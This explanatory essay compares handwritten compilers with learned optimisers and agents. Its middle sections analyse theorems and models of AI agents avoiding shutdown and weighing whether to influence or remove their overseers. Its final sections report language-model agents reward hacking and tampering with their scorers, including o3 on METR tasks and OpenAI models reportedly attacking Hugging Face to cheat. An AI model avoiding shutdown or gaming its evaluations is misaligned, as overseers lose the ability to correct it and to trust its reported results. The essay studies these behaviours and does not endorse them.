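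One theorem covers every discount factor. It applies if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, once we relabel some of the states, and the agent can't reach the same states by some other route. The first action is then optimal under at least as many reassignments of the rewards to states as the second. Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so a second theorem has a weaker condition. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, and compares the sets of states in which they could end up.

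Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. If there are other states in which the agent could stay for good, then ending up outside the shutdown state is optimal under at least as many ways of assigning the rewards as ending up in it. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

"At least as many" is a weaker claim than Saklakov's description of the result as covering almost all rewards, which the theorems don't establish. In the Pac-Man example, the figure is only two thirds. The theorems are also about optimal policies and assume that the agent can observe the state it is in. If only the reward in the next state counts, and each state's reward comes from the same distribution, an action gains no advantage from leading to more options later.

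The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this counting argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can do harmless things like counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same argument implies that most agents will go there. We could then make agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, we have to ask why the number of states should be evidence about shutdown either.

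The objection is right that we can't treat the theorems as predictions about a particular agent. In the earlier example, we could split "off" into a thousand different off states, each worth 0, and the totals would still be 5.26 and 9, because they depend on the reward for each state. The number of states matters only if we don't know the rewards, and even then we need some reason to think that each way of assigning them is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking.

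Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to agents that are not optimal. The results require only that changing some parameter can redirect the agent's choices from death to survival in the right way. Even an agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random qualifies, since it survives two thirds of the time. A tendency to survive is therefore weak evidence that a system is trying to survive.

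None of this gives a compiler a reason to avoid shutdown. STOKE, the random superoptimiser, is easy to redirect, but only towards other properties of programs. All its possible outcomes are sequences of instructions, and none of them corresponds to Pac-Man's death. If we drew a larger diagram in which the choice of instructions affected whether people kept using STOKE, its search would still optimise only the program.

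### When an override counts as a loss

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a preprint, takes a different approach that doesn't count rewards. Clark considers an agent whose goal takes time to achieve, and people who can override the agent at any point. If the agent would achieve X* without any overrides, v is the chance of an override, and L is the average loss when one happens, then it can expect to achieve

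> X* − vL

As long as L is positive, a higher chance of override means the agent achieves less. Clark admits that this is almost true by definition once the conditions are in place, so we need to examine the conditions.

The most important assumption is that the agent doesn't expect overrides to correct its mistakes. Suppose the agent loses 40 in work whenever it is overridden, which has a 10% chance of happening. It then loses 4 on average from oversight. But if half of the overrides also catch a mistake that would have lost it 100, each override saves 50 on average. L, the net loss per override, becomes −10, and oversight is worth 1 to the agent. The agent may be completely certain about its goal and still value oversight, as long as it expects to make mistakes sometimes in pursuing that goal and expects people to catch enough of them.

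Clark restricts the claim to goals that don't themselves require human welfare. An agent whose goal was human welfare would defeat its own purpose by getting rid of everyone, but Clark argues it might still gain from influencing the few people who can override it.

Even when overrides are a pure loss, the agent doesn't necessarily resist them. Clark compares accepting oversight with becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers and removing them. The gain from one of these alternatives over acceptance is

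> R = qΔ − k − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is how much of the loss it recovers, and k is what it costs to try. The attempt provokes an override with probability p, which replaces the usual expected loss d with a larger loss d′. Continue the example with d = 4, and suppose an attempt to influence the overseers costs 1 and has a 50% chance of recovering 3. If it has a 20% chance of provoking an override that costs 40, the gain is

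> 0.5 × 3 − 1 − 0.2 × (40 − 4) = −6.7

The agent does better by accepting oversight. Clark's argument therefore shows that such an agent would benefit from less oversight, other things being equal, but not what the agent will do about it.

A compilation also takes time, and a user who interrupts it may lose the optimised program, so in principle a user's impatience makes even a compiler's task less likely to succeed. But of the four responses, the compiler can only accept the interruption.

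### Penalties that designers add on purpose

Some state-dependent penalties are meant to make an agent safer. In Saklakov's model, designers can subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward if it takes control from people. With a discount factor of 0.9, any amount above 9 − 5.26 = 3.74 makes the agent leave the switch alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the amount has to be almost 90. A penalty that works for a short-sighted agent can therefore fail if someone later lengthens the agent's horizon without raising the penalty. Saklakov deals with this by modelling a properly aligned agent as one with an enormous penalty, which works mathematically but leaves open how to build such an agent.

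Other penalties aim at side effects in general. A robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly might knock over a vase if breaking it loses no points. Designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. Alex Turner, whose thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the power-seeking theorems, has also worked on a more general method called *attainable utility preservation*. It compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals after an action and after doing nothing, and penalises large differences in either direction. Breaking the vase rules out any goal that needs an intact vase. Disabling an off switch makes almost any goal that takes time easier to achieve, so the method discourages that as well.

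These penalties have the same mathematical form as the loss from shutdown, since both depend on states that the agent can change. But designers choose these penalties to discourage the agent from interfering, whereas the loss from shutdown arises without anyone choosing it and can encourage interference. Removing every state-dependent penalty to make AI safer would therefore be a mistake, because it would remove the useful ones too.

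A compiler mostly lacks such penalties because its constraint already rules out the harm they would prevent. It must preserve the program's observable behaviour, so it cannot save time by deleting a feature. A delivery robot has no comparable list of what must stay the same in the world.

### Having something to lose

On the biological view from the previous section, even the shutdown agent lacks a goal of its own, because its reward comes from its designers. *A Matter of Time* attributes the difference between living things and machines to what it calls precariousness. The structures that keep a cell going constantly decay, and the cell soon ceases to exist unless it rebuilds them, using processes that depend on those same structures. On this view, a system is goal-directed when its activity is biased towards keeping the system viable.

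A system doesn't have a state-dependent penalty just because it is stable. *A Matter of Time* points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all maintain or return to a characteristic state, but the standards by which they succeed or fail have different origins. A thermostat fails if the room is too cold for the person who set it, whereas a cell fails if it can no longer maintain itself.

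Compilers need maintenance, but programmers do that work. A compiler that nobody updates will eventually produce poor code for new processors, or none at all. Going unused, however, doesn't damage a compiler stored on a disk. Even Thompson's corrupted compiler, which copied its hidden code into each new version, relied on people to run it.

The account also separates self-maintenance from agency, which requires a system to adjust its interactions with its environment in anticipation of what might happen. This resembles the distinction between having a state-dependent penalty and having a planning horizon long enough to act on it. A simple organism could have a great deal to lose but very little foresight. The agent with the off switch has foresight but no decaying body, and it still disables the switch because doing so has a value of 9, compared with 5.26 for leaving it alone.

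## What changes when the optimiser is a learned policy that adapts?

A compiler's cost table is part of the compiler, so anyone with the source code can look up the cost of a division and change it. The weights of a trained neural network, however, need not contain the reward that guided their adjustment. The network may pursue that reward, something that happened to go along with it in training, or nothing in particular. A trained network also need not adapt when circumstances change, and several compilers with trained parts don't.

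### What the reward does

Imagine a policy that decides whether to inline a function call and has only one weight, θ. It inlines with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. A standard training method called REINFORCE changes the weight after each attempt:

> change in θ = learning rate × reward × slope of ln(probability of the action taken)

Suppose the policy inlines the call and the program shrinks by 4 bytes, for a reward of 4. At θ = 0 the slope is 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.2 and the chance of inlining to about 55%. If training stops there, the finished policy stores the weight of 0.2 but not the reward of 4. A reward of 2 with a learning rate of 0.2 would have produced the same weight.

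Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, made the general argument in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Reward strengthens some of a network's tendencies and weakens others, and a network can acquire well-rewarded tendencies without seeking reward. It might still come to seek reward, but that would need its own explanation. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) cites the essay as a reason for caution about the theorems. Even if most rewards favour seeking power, a trained agent may not have learned to optimise its reward.

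Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The *base objective* is what the training process uses to choose between possible networks. If the chosen network itself runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective that guides its search is the *mesa-objective*. The *behavioural objective* is whatever the system appears from outside to be optimising. Every system has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, since we can always say that a bottle cap aims to behave like a bottle cap, but only a system that runs a search internally has a mesa-objective.

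"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which is the base objective. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training can't favour one over the other. If we then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the two objectives lead to different places. After training, the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective, so it will pursue whichever objective it learned.

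Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this *inner alignment* problem, a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, from the *outer* problem, a gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. A handwritten instruction selector can have a version of the outer problem, because its cost table can be wrong about the processor. It doesn't have the inner problem, because it minimises the numbers in the table whether or not they are accurate.

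### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. An agent was trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent could miss it and carry on to the end of the level. It could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, although the feedback it received in training was correct.

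Later work found that fairly modest changes could prevent the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, and the agent again typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. But when the coin's position varied within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to go to coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) kept the original training levels, with the coin always on the right. A standard agent still misgeneralised after 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels. A different algorithm, ACE, continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward information there, and learned to go for the coin.

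None of this shows that the agent was a mesa-optimiser. An agent that searched for routes to the right-hand wall would behave this way, but so would one that relied on habits such as running right and jumping over obstacles. We would need to look inside the network to tell them apart, though the result is the same for someone who wants the coin collected.

### Two instruction sequences and a new chip

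Roughly, *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. This test doesn't require finding an objective in the weights.

Suppose instruction sequences A and B do the same job, and a cost table lists A at 3 cycles and B at 4. Then a new chip comes out on which A takes 4 cycles and B takes 3.

| System | Choice on the new chip | What has to happen before it picks B |
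|---|---|---|
| Compiler with a fixed table | A | Somebody edits the table |
| Learned policy, retrained on the new chip | B | People run the training again |
| Agent that can time the code | B, within the same run | It measures both sequences |

Before the retraining, the learned policy picks A, as the compiler does. Afterwards it picks B, but the system that adapted includes the training procedure and the people who decided to run it. One could also say that the fixed compiler is part of a system that adapts, since its programmers will probably correct the table one day.

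The test therefore depends on where we draw the boundary. MacDermott and colleagues make a related criticism. The method in *Discovering Agents* relies on "mechanism" variables, which represent how each part of a system would respond to changes, but it doesn't define what counts as one. We can draw their example of the mouse and the cheese with or without these variables. The method finds an agent only in the diagram that includes them, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation. In the chip example, the learned policy would count as an agent only if the diagram included a box for "how training responds to the chip".

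Timing the code is less ambiguous, but it doesn't require learning. An autotuner would also switch to B if A and B were among its options. By this test, an ordinary autotuner is more of an agent than a neural network with fixed weights.

### A neural network inside LLVM

LLVM already has a neural network that decides which function calls to inline when the aim is small code. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to replace handwritten rules. The network visits each call in a program in turn and chooses whether to inline it.

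Trofin and colleagues describe the task as a Markov decision process. The state is the current call graph, a map of which functions call which, together with the call under consideration. In principle, the reward for inlining is

> caller's size before − caller's size after + size of the called function, if it can now be deleted

Take a function of 30 bytes that the program calls in two places, and suppose each inlining makes the caller 12 bytes longer. The first inlining has a reward of −12. The second also allows the compiler to delete the original function, so its reward is −12 + 30 = 18. Inlining both calls saves 6 bytes in total, but a policy that counted only the next step would refuse the first one and never get there. Training aims at the total, so the network can learn to accept the early loss. (The compiler doesn't know the final sizes while it is inlining, so in practice training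 used the size of compiled files.)

The network produced code up to 7% smaller than LLVM's `-Oz` setting, which optimises for code size. It also worked well on programs outside its training data, and on the same programs after months of further development.

This learned policy has a state that its own actions change and a reward that can depend on later steps, but it behaves much like the rules it replaced. Trofin and colleagues call training during ordinary use an "anti-goal", because it would slow compilation and the same source code might no longer give the same output. They train the network beforehand and build it into the compiler with its weights fixed. Separate handwritten code carries out the inlining, so a bad decision can make a program larger but can't change its meaning. The network would go on making the same decisions even if people came to value small code differently or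 stopped using the compiler.

Engineers did give up the ability to read and edit the policy. If a handwritten rule inlines too much, an engineer can lower a threshold. If the network inlines too much, Trofin and colleagues suggest adding the problem programs to the training data and retraining. If that fails, engineers can look for information the network lacks, and then call in a machine-learning expert. When there is no time for this, they can go back to an older network or to the manual rules.

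Automated search can also produce readable rules. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write inlining rules in C++, starting from a rule that never inlined anything. For each candidate, they rebuilt the compiler, used it to compile a large search application and measured the result. The language model then revised the most promising candidates. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's handwritten rules did. Adding a separate program to tune the numbers in the rules improved the result further.

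The finished rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in the manual version. A reader can see, for example, that it favours inlining functions with only one caller, because this removes both the call and the original function. It reduced the size of more than ten other programs by 8.79% on average. The neural network Google was using, then about two years old, achieved 8.52%. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the shorter code, because a rule that also had to consider speed might be longer.

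One of these policies is a block of weights and the other is ordinary source code, but they do the same job about equally well, and neither changes while the compiler is running. If training alone made a system agent-like, it would be odd for that to depend on the format of the result.

### Looking 45 passes ahead

Choosing which passes to run, and in what order, gives a policy more to plan. In *Static Neural Compiler Optimization via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mammadli, Jannesari and Wolf (2020) trained a network to pick passes one at a time. If a pass changes a program's running time from T to T′, the reward is ln(T/T′), so the rewards for a sequence of passes add up to the reward for the overall change in running time. For example, a pass that slows a program from 10 seconds to 12 gets a reward of −0.18. If it allows the next pass to cut the time to 6 seconds, that pass gets 0.69. The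 total is 0.51, which is ln(10/6).

On the programs it had trained on, the network's versions ran 2.24 times as fast as unoptimised code, slightly better than 2.17 for LLVM's `-O3`. On other programs they were slower than `-O3`'s, at 2.38 times against 2.67. In this failure, unlike the one in CoinRun, the skill itself didn't carry over. Mammadli and colleagues also measured running times on only one hardware configuration for each network, so each was tuned to that hardware. They would have to train it again for a chip that reversed the speeds of A and B.

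In *CompilerDream*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the compiler. The model takes a summary of the program so far and a proposed pass, and predicts how the program will change and what the reward will be. A second network learns to choose passes by training on these predictions, which takes much less computation than running the real compiler each time.

An attempt can last 45 passes. In one typical case, only 8 of the 45 changed the number of instructions, but some of the others prepared the code for later passes, so looking ahead is important. On a standard set of 23 programs, the network reduced code size by a factor of 1.068 relative to `-Oz` on its first attempt, in about three seconds. A random search lasting nearly three hours reached 1.062. A version trained on 110,240 other programs beat `-Oz` on six of eight test sets and was about 1% worse on the other two. These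 figures count instructions in the intermediate code. Deng and colleagues did not try to optimise speed, which is much noisier to measure.

CompilerDream has many of the features people worry about in an agent: a reward, a long horizon and a learned model that predicts the consequences of its actions. But it observes only statistics about a program and the passes it has already chosen, and it can act only by choosing more passes, so it can't represent somebody switching it off or do anything about it. Lengthening its horizon from 45 passes to 45,000 wouldn't change that.

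### Language models that measure as they go

Using a language model doesn't necessarily widen the set of actions. *AwareCompiler* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to analyse a program's statistics in words, consult a store of compiler knowledge and then output a list of passes. The best version cut the instruction count by 30.03% on average, almost the same as the 29.98% for `-Oz`. General-purpose models from 2025 without this training cut it by between 8.5% and 27%. All the models chose from the same 124 LLVM passes.

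ACCLAIM, a system described in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026), has much more freedom. A language model guides it, using tools that include the parts of an ordinary compiler and other language-model agents that can rewrite a program's source code, intermediate code or machine instructions. After each rewrite, ACCLAIM runs the new version on test inputs, checks its output and times it. The guiding model receives the results and chooses what to try next, and it can go back to an earlier stage.

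One of ACCLAIM's successes is close to the example of A and B. A program multiplied a number by 7. LLVM can replace this with a shift, which multiplies by 8, and a subtraction, but it left the multiplication in place because its cost model was wrong about it. ACCLAIM tried the replacement and measured the result. The program's speedup over ordinary compilation rose from 1.06 to 1.16, without anyone first having to correct the cost model.

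On a sample of 100 programs, ACCLAIM's average speedup over `-O3` was 1.25. One program ran 1,384 times as fast, and without it the average would be about 1.16, slightly below the 1.18 of a simpler version that rewrote only source code. The median speedup was 1.10. ACCLAIM has to check its rewrites because only about half of them passed all their tests. A compiler's rules usually don't need such checks.

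The language model in ACCLAIM has fixed weights, like the network in LLVM, but it adapts during a run because it receives measurements and can act on them. So whether a system's weights are still changing is a poor guide to whether its behaviour will adapt. A better guide is what the system can observe and what it can do in response.

### Shutdown in an unfamiliar situation

Some learned agents can choose from more than passes and rewrites, and their options may include shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar ask what such an agent would do in a situation that training never covered. They assume that it has learned some goal consistent with everything it did in training. That goal needn't be the training reward, so the assumption is compatible with Turner's point. In CoinRun, for instance, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are consistent with the agent's behaviour in training.

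Suppose the agent now arrives somewhere new, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states that it can keep returning to. Training did not limit the values its goal assigns to these new states. Say the goal assigns a one-time value of 20 to shutdown and 1 per step to staying in some other state. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 10, so the agent prefers shutdown. If we swap the two values, the new goal fits the training equally well, but staying is worth 200 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent prefers to stay.

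If there are n states like this, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown, which is half when n is 1 and 90% when n is 9. A higher discount factor can increase n.

The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list as needing further work. All rewards must be zero or more, which rules out the earlier case of an agent that is penalised for every step it stays on. The agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Most importantly, every goal that fits must be equally likely to result from training.

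CoinRun gives some reason to doubt that last assumption. Both goals fitted the training, but the agents markedly preferred the end of the level. Something about the game or the learning method favoured that goal, and a similar bias could arise for or against shutdown. The proportion also depends on how finely we divide the world into states, which was Thorstad's objection to the earlier theorems. It doesn't apply to the inlining network, because shutdown isn't one of the network's two actions.

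### Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

An agent can't plan around shutdown unless it has some idea of what its actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents must have learned this if they accept a wide range of goals as instructions, including long sequences of steps, and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. A *world model* here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state.

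The proof recovers the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door, and we tell the agent to press it 100 times. We let the agent choose between two targets, "the door opens more than k times" and "the door opens k times or fewer". A competent agent will choose the first target when k is small and the second when k is large. If it switches at around k = 70, the door must open about 70% of the time. We learned this from the agent's choices alone, so its policy must contain this information.

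If δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, and n is the number of steps in the longest goals it can handle, the error in the recovered probability is at most

> √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a small artificial world with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

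A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach with their next action. Nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's policy, so the agent doesn't need a world model. This fits the earlier comparison between compilers and myopic agents. Neither theorem covers the inlining network, which has one built-in task and takes no goal as input. CompilerDream has a world model only because its designers chose to train one.

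Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but they note that this doesn't prove the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The second assumption rules out permanent shutdown, since an agent that is off for good can't reach any other state. Krakovna and Kramar's result requires a final state like this, so the two theorems can't simply be combined into a proof that capable agents will foresee being shut down and avoid it.

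## What happens when compilers and learned agents are set the same task?

Programmers now use both compilers and AI agents to make code run faster, and both sometimes meet the written requirements in a way that defeats the purpose of those requirements. Compilers have deleted safety checks, and one of Intel's compilers contained an optimisation aimed at a single benchmark. Agents built on language models have gone further and interfered with the process that scored them. But these agents could also act in many more ways than a compiler can, so the difference may not come from learning.

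### How a compiler can lawfully delete a safety check

The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program performs certain operations, such as dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer (one that doesn't point to anything). Programmers call this *undefined behaviour*. One reason for it is that processors differ. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on an ARM processor and 1 on an x86. If the standard required one answer, compilers for some processors would have to add a test to most shifts, which would slow programs down. The standard instead leaves it to programmers to avoid such shifts, and lets the compiler assume that they have.

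Earlier we wrote the compiler's constraint as B(C) ⊆ B(S), meaning that the compiled program may only do what the source allows. If an input triggers undefined behaviour, the source allows any behaviour for that input, so the constraint rules nothing out.

Suppose a programmer wants to catch numbers that are too large:

```c
if (x + 100 < x)
  return ERROR;
```

Here `x` is a signed 32-bit number, which can be at most 2,147,483,647. If we add 100 to that on an ordinary processor, the result wraps around to −2,147,483,549, which is less than `x`, so the check seems to work. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler can assume it never happens. Then `x + 100` is always greater than `x`, the condition is always false, and the compiler removes the check as dead code.

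A case from the Linux kernel was more serious. A function read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so GCC inferred from the read that the pointer couldn't be null and deleted the check. The programmer's mistake would normally have caused a crash at worst, but without the check, an attacker could use it to gain control of the system.

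To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues built a tool called Stack. It optimises a program twice, and only the second time does it assume that undefined behaviour never happens. Any code that only the second round can remove or simplify depends on undefined behaviour. They ran Stack on the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and it found code that depends on undefined behaviour in 3,471 of them, or about 40%.

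That figure doesn't mean 40% of the packages had lost a safety check. In the database PostgreSQL, for example, Stack produced 68 reports. The developers quickly fixed 9 of these after Wang and colleagues showed them how to crash the database. Another 29 concerned checks that two commercial compilers already deleted, 26 concerned checks that no compiler in the study had yet deleted, and 4 were harmless. Across all the software Wang and colleagues examined, developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs.

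Compilers delete more of these checks as they improve. Wang and colleagues tried six typical checks on four versions of GCC:

| GCC version | Released | Checks deleted, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.95.3 | 2001 | 1 |
| 3.4.6 | 2006 | 2 |
| 4.2.1 | 2007 | 3 |
| 4.8.1 | 2013 | 5 |

This is partly because later versions better analyse which values a variable can take, so they can prove that more code is unnecessary. The proofs rely on an assumption that earlier versions also made.

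Compiler writers argue that the programs are broken and that programmers should fix them. Programmers reply that the compilers are too aggressive. Wang and colleagues think both have a point. A compiler could keep the check on `x` with little overhead, because many processors set a flag when an addition overflows, and the standard allows this. GCC also has an option that makes signed numbers wrap around, though it makes programs somewhat slower. But GCC can't determine which behaviour the programmer would prefer. It has no representation of what a check is for, so it treats a safety check like any other comparison it can prove false.

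### A compiler tuned to one benchmark

SPEC, which publishes standard tests of computer speed, gives every tester the same source code, and testers supply their own compilers. Companies that make both processors and compilers therefore have a reason to tune their compilers to the tests. To prevent this, the rules for the CPU 2017 tests require every optimisation to improve "a class of programs larger than" the tests themselves (SPEC, 2020). SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a general optimisation that happens to help its tests from one aimed only at them.

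In February 2024, SPEC attached a notice to over 2,000 results that used Intel's compiler, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number at over 2,600. The notice appears, for instance, on SPEC's results page for one server, *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023). SPEC had ruled that the compiler used prior knowledge of the code and data in one test, which converts XML documents, to perform an optimisation with "narrow applicability". SPEC left the old results in its database but said it would publish no more that used the optimisation.

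ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a server tested with the optimisation to one with a newer, faster processor and a later compiler that lacked it. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on the XML one. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimisation raised Intel's overall scores by a single-digit percentage. The effect is small because the overall score is the geometric mean of ten results, so making one program 50% faster raises the score by only about 4% (1.5^(1/10) ≈ 1.04).

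The compiler wasn't trying to do well on SPEC's tests. It received no score, and it would have made the same change even if SPEC had dropped the XML program. Its developers supplied the knowledge of the test, and they stood to gain from a better result. Nobody outside Intel seems to know exactly what the optimisation did, but a reader commenting on ServeTheHome's article suggests that similar code may appear in other programs, in which case the optimisation may also have had some ordinary use.

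Training can produce, without anyone intending it, the same kind of narrow trick that people supplied to Intel's compiler. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes networks that learned to detect pneumonia from chest scans. They relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Like the compiler, they did well on particular data for reasons that didn't carry over, and they couldn't alter the process that scored them.

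### Agents that raised the score without speeding up the code

Language models make many more plain mistakes than compilers do. Mikek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models asked to optimise code got it wrong between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. In one study, the best model without special training produced incorrect code in 42% of its attempts to rewrite assembly programs. This is partly because their training data contains little assembly. Assembly makes up 0.08% of one popular collection of code, compared with 13% for C and C++.

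Most of these mistakes aren't exploits, because wrong code that fails its tests earns nothing. The greater concern is code that passes. ACCLAIM, the system that Mikek and colleagues built, has a task that looks much like a compiler's:

| | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Lower the estimated cost | Preserve the program's meaning |
| ACCLAIM | Raise the measured speed | Pass every test |

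A program can pass every test without preserving the original's meaning, as STOKE's wrong candidates showed. The objective is also now measured rather than looked up in a table, which leaves it open to interference.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. This can happen on *GSO*, a set of tasks in which AI models speed up real software. A model passes a task if the software still works correctly and the model achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. If the expert made a program five times as fast, the model has to make it at least 4.75 times as fast. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them*, by GSO's developers, warns that a change can pass all these checks through reward hacking, because the tests measure only results.

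In February 2025 Sakana AI announced large speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write code for graphics processors. The company soon acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the code that evaluated it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model often did something similar. One of METR's tasks is to speed up a script that trains a language model, while leaving the resulting weights almost unchanged.

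*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week project for a course run by BlueDot, repeated this task. Another language model classed all ten of o3's runs as reward hacking. Clearer instructions didn't help, but when the prompt included a more situational instruction, the number fell to three in ten, and the other seven runs looked like honest attempts.

If the new instruction had made no difference, the thirteen hacks in twenty runs would have split this unevenly, in this direction, only about once in 650 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the project was small, relied on an automatic judge and tried more than one wording. The result suggests that o3 could attempt the task honestly, and that the wording affected whether it did. No wording would have had this effect on a compiler, because compilers discard comments before optimising.

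Sometimes a test leaves no honest way to pass. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking on programming problems, includes nine problems labelled ambiguous. In some, the instructions allow several answers but the tests accept only one. In others, the tests contradict the instructions. Models hacked these problems much more often than the rest. What a model should do in such cases is debatable, as is what a compiler should do with undefined behaviour.

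### Gaming the score and changing the scorer

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two things that "reward hacking" can cover. In their running example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid, and its reward is

> diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area

An agent *games* this formula if it gets a high score in an unintended way without changing the formula. It *tampers* with its reward if it changes the formula or the information that goes into it. For example, if the agent changed a minus sign to a plus, it could get a high score by collecting rocks.

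Everitt and colleagues give a simple condition for when tampering can be useful to an agent. There has to be a causal path that runs from the agent's action, through the scorer, to the reward. We can draw the paths for a compiler and for an agent that works on the same computer as its scorer:

> Compiler: choice → code → estimated cost
>
> Agent: choice → code → score, and also choice → scorer → score

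In the diagram, the compiler's cost table affects the estimated cost, but no arrow runs from the compiler's choices to the table. However sophisticated the compiler is, it therefore can't lower the estimated cost by changing the table. The agent's choices can also affect its score through the scorer, so tampering with the scorer could raise the score. Everitt and colleagues stress that such a diagram can only rule out an incentive, so the path through the scorer doesn't establish that the agent will use it.

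By this criterion, GCC's deletion of safety checks is closer to gaming than to tampering. GCC exploits what the C standard permits but doesn't change the standard, its own cost table or anyone's measurements. People did the gaming in the Intel case, while some of the learned agents tampered.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the problem has worsened. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, so it did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's ability.

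Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero lists two studies that found they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. He is more confident that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. GCC's record is simpler in that later versions deleted more of the six checks. But those versions could only apply their rules more widely and had no new kinds of action available.

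### What else differs besides learning

It would be easy to conclude that learned systems tamper with their scorers and handwritten ones don't. But o3 differed from a compiler in other ways too:

| System | Learned? | Possible actions | Can it reach the scorer? | What protects correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compiler | No | Apply fixed rewrites | No | Rules written to preserve meaning |
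| STOKE | No | Try sequences of instructions | No | Tests, then a proof |
| LLVM's inlining network | Yes | Inline a call or leave it | No | Handwritten code does the inlining |
| o3 on METR's task | Yes | Run commands and edit files | To some extent | A comparison of the final weights |

The inlining network learned from a reward but can't tamper with its scorer, because neither of its two actions can affect it. So learning isn't enough to make tampering possible. The table has no example of the opposite case, a system that can affect its scorer but has learned nothing.

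Let h be how often a system tampers. The comparison between an agent and a compiler gives us

> h(learned, access) − h(not learned, no access)

which we can split into two parts:

> [h(learned, access) − h(not learned, access)] + [h(not learned, access) − h(not learned, no access)]

The first part is the effect of learning and the second is the effect of access. Both depend on h(not learned, access), which we don't know. Suppose an agent tampers in 80% of runs and a compiler never does. If a handwritten search program with access also tampered in 80% of runs, learning would explain none of the difference. If it never tampered, access would have no effect without learning.

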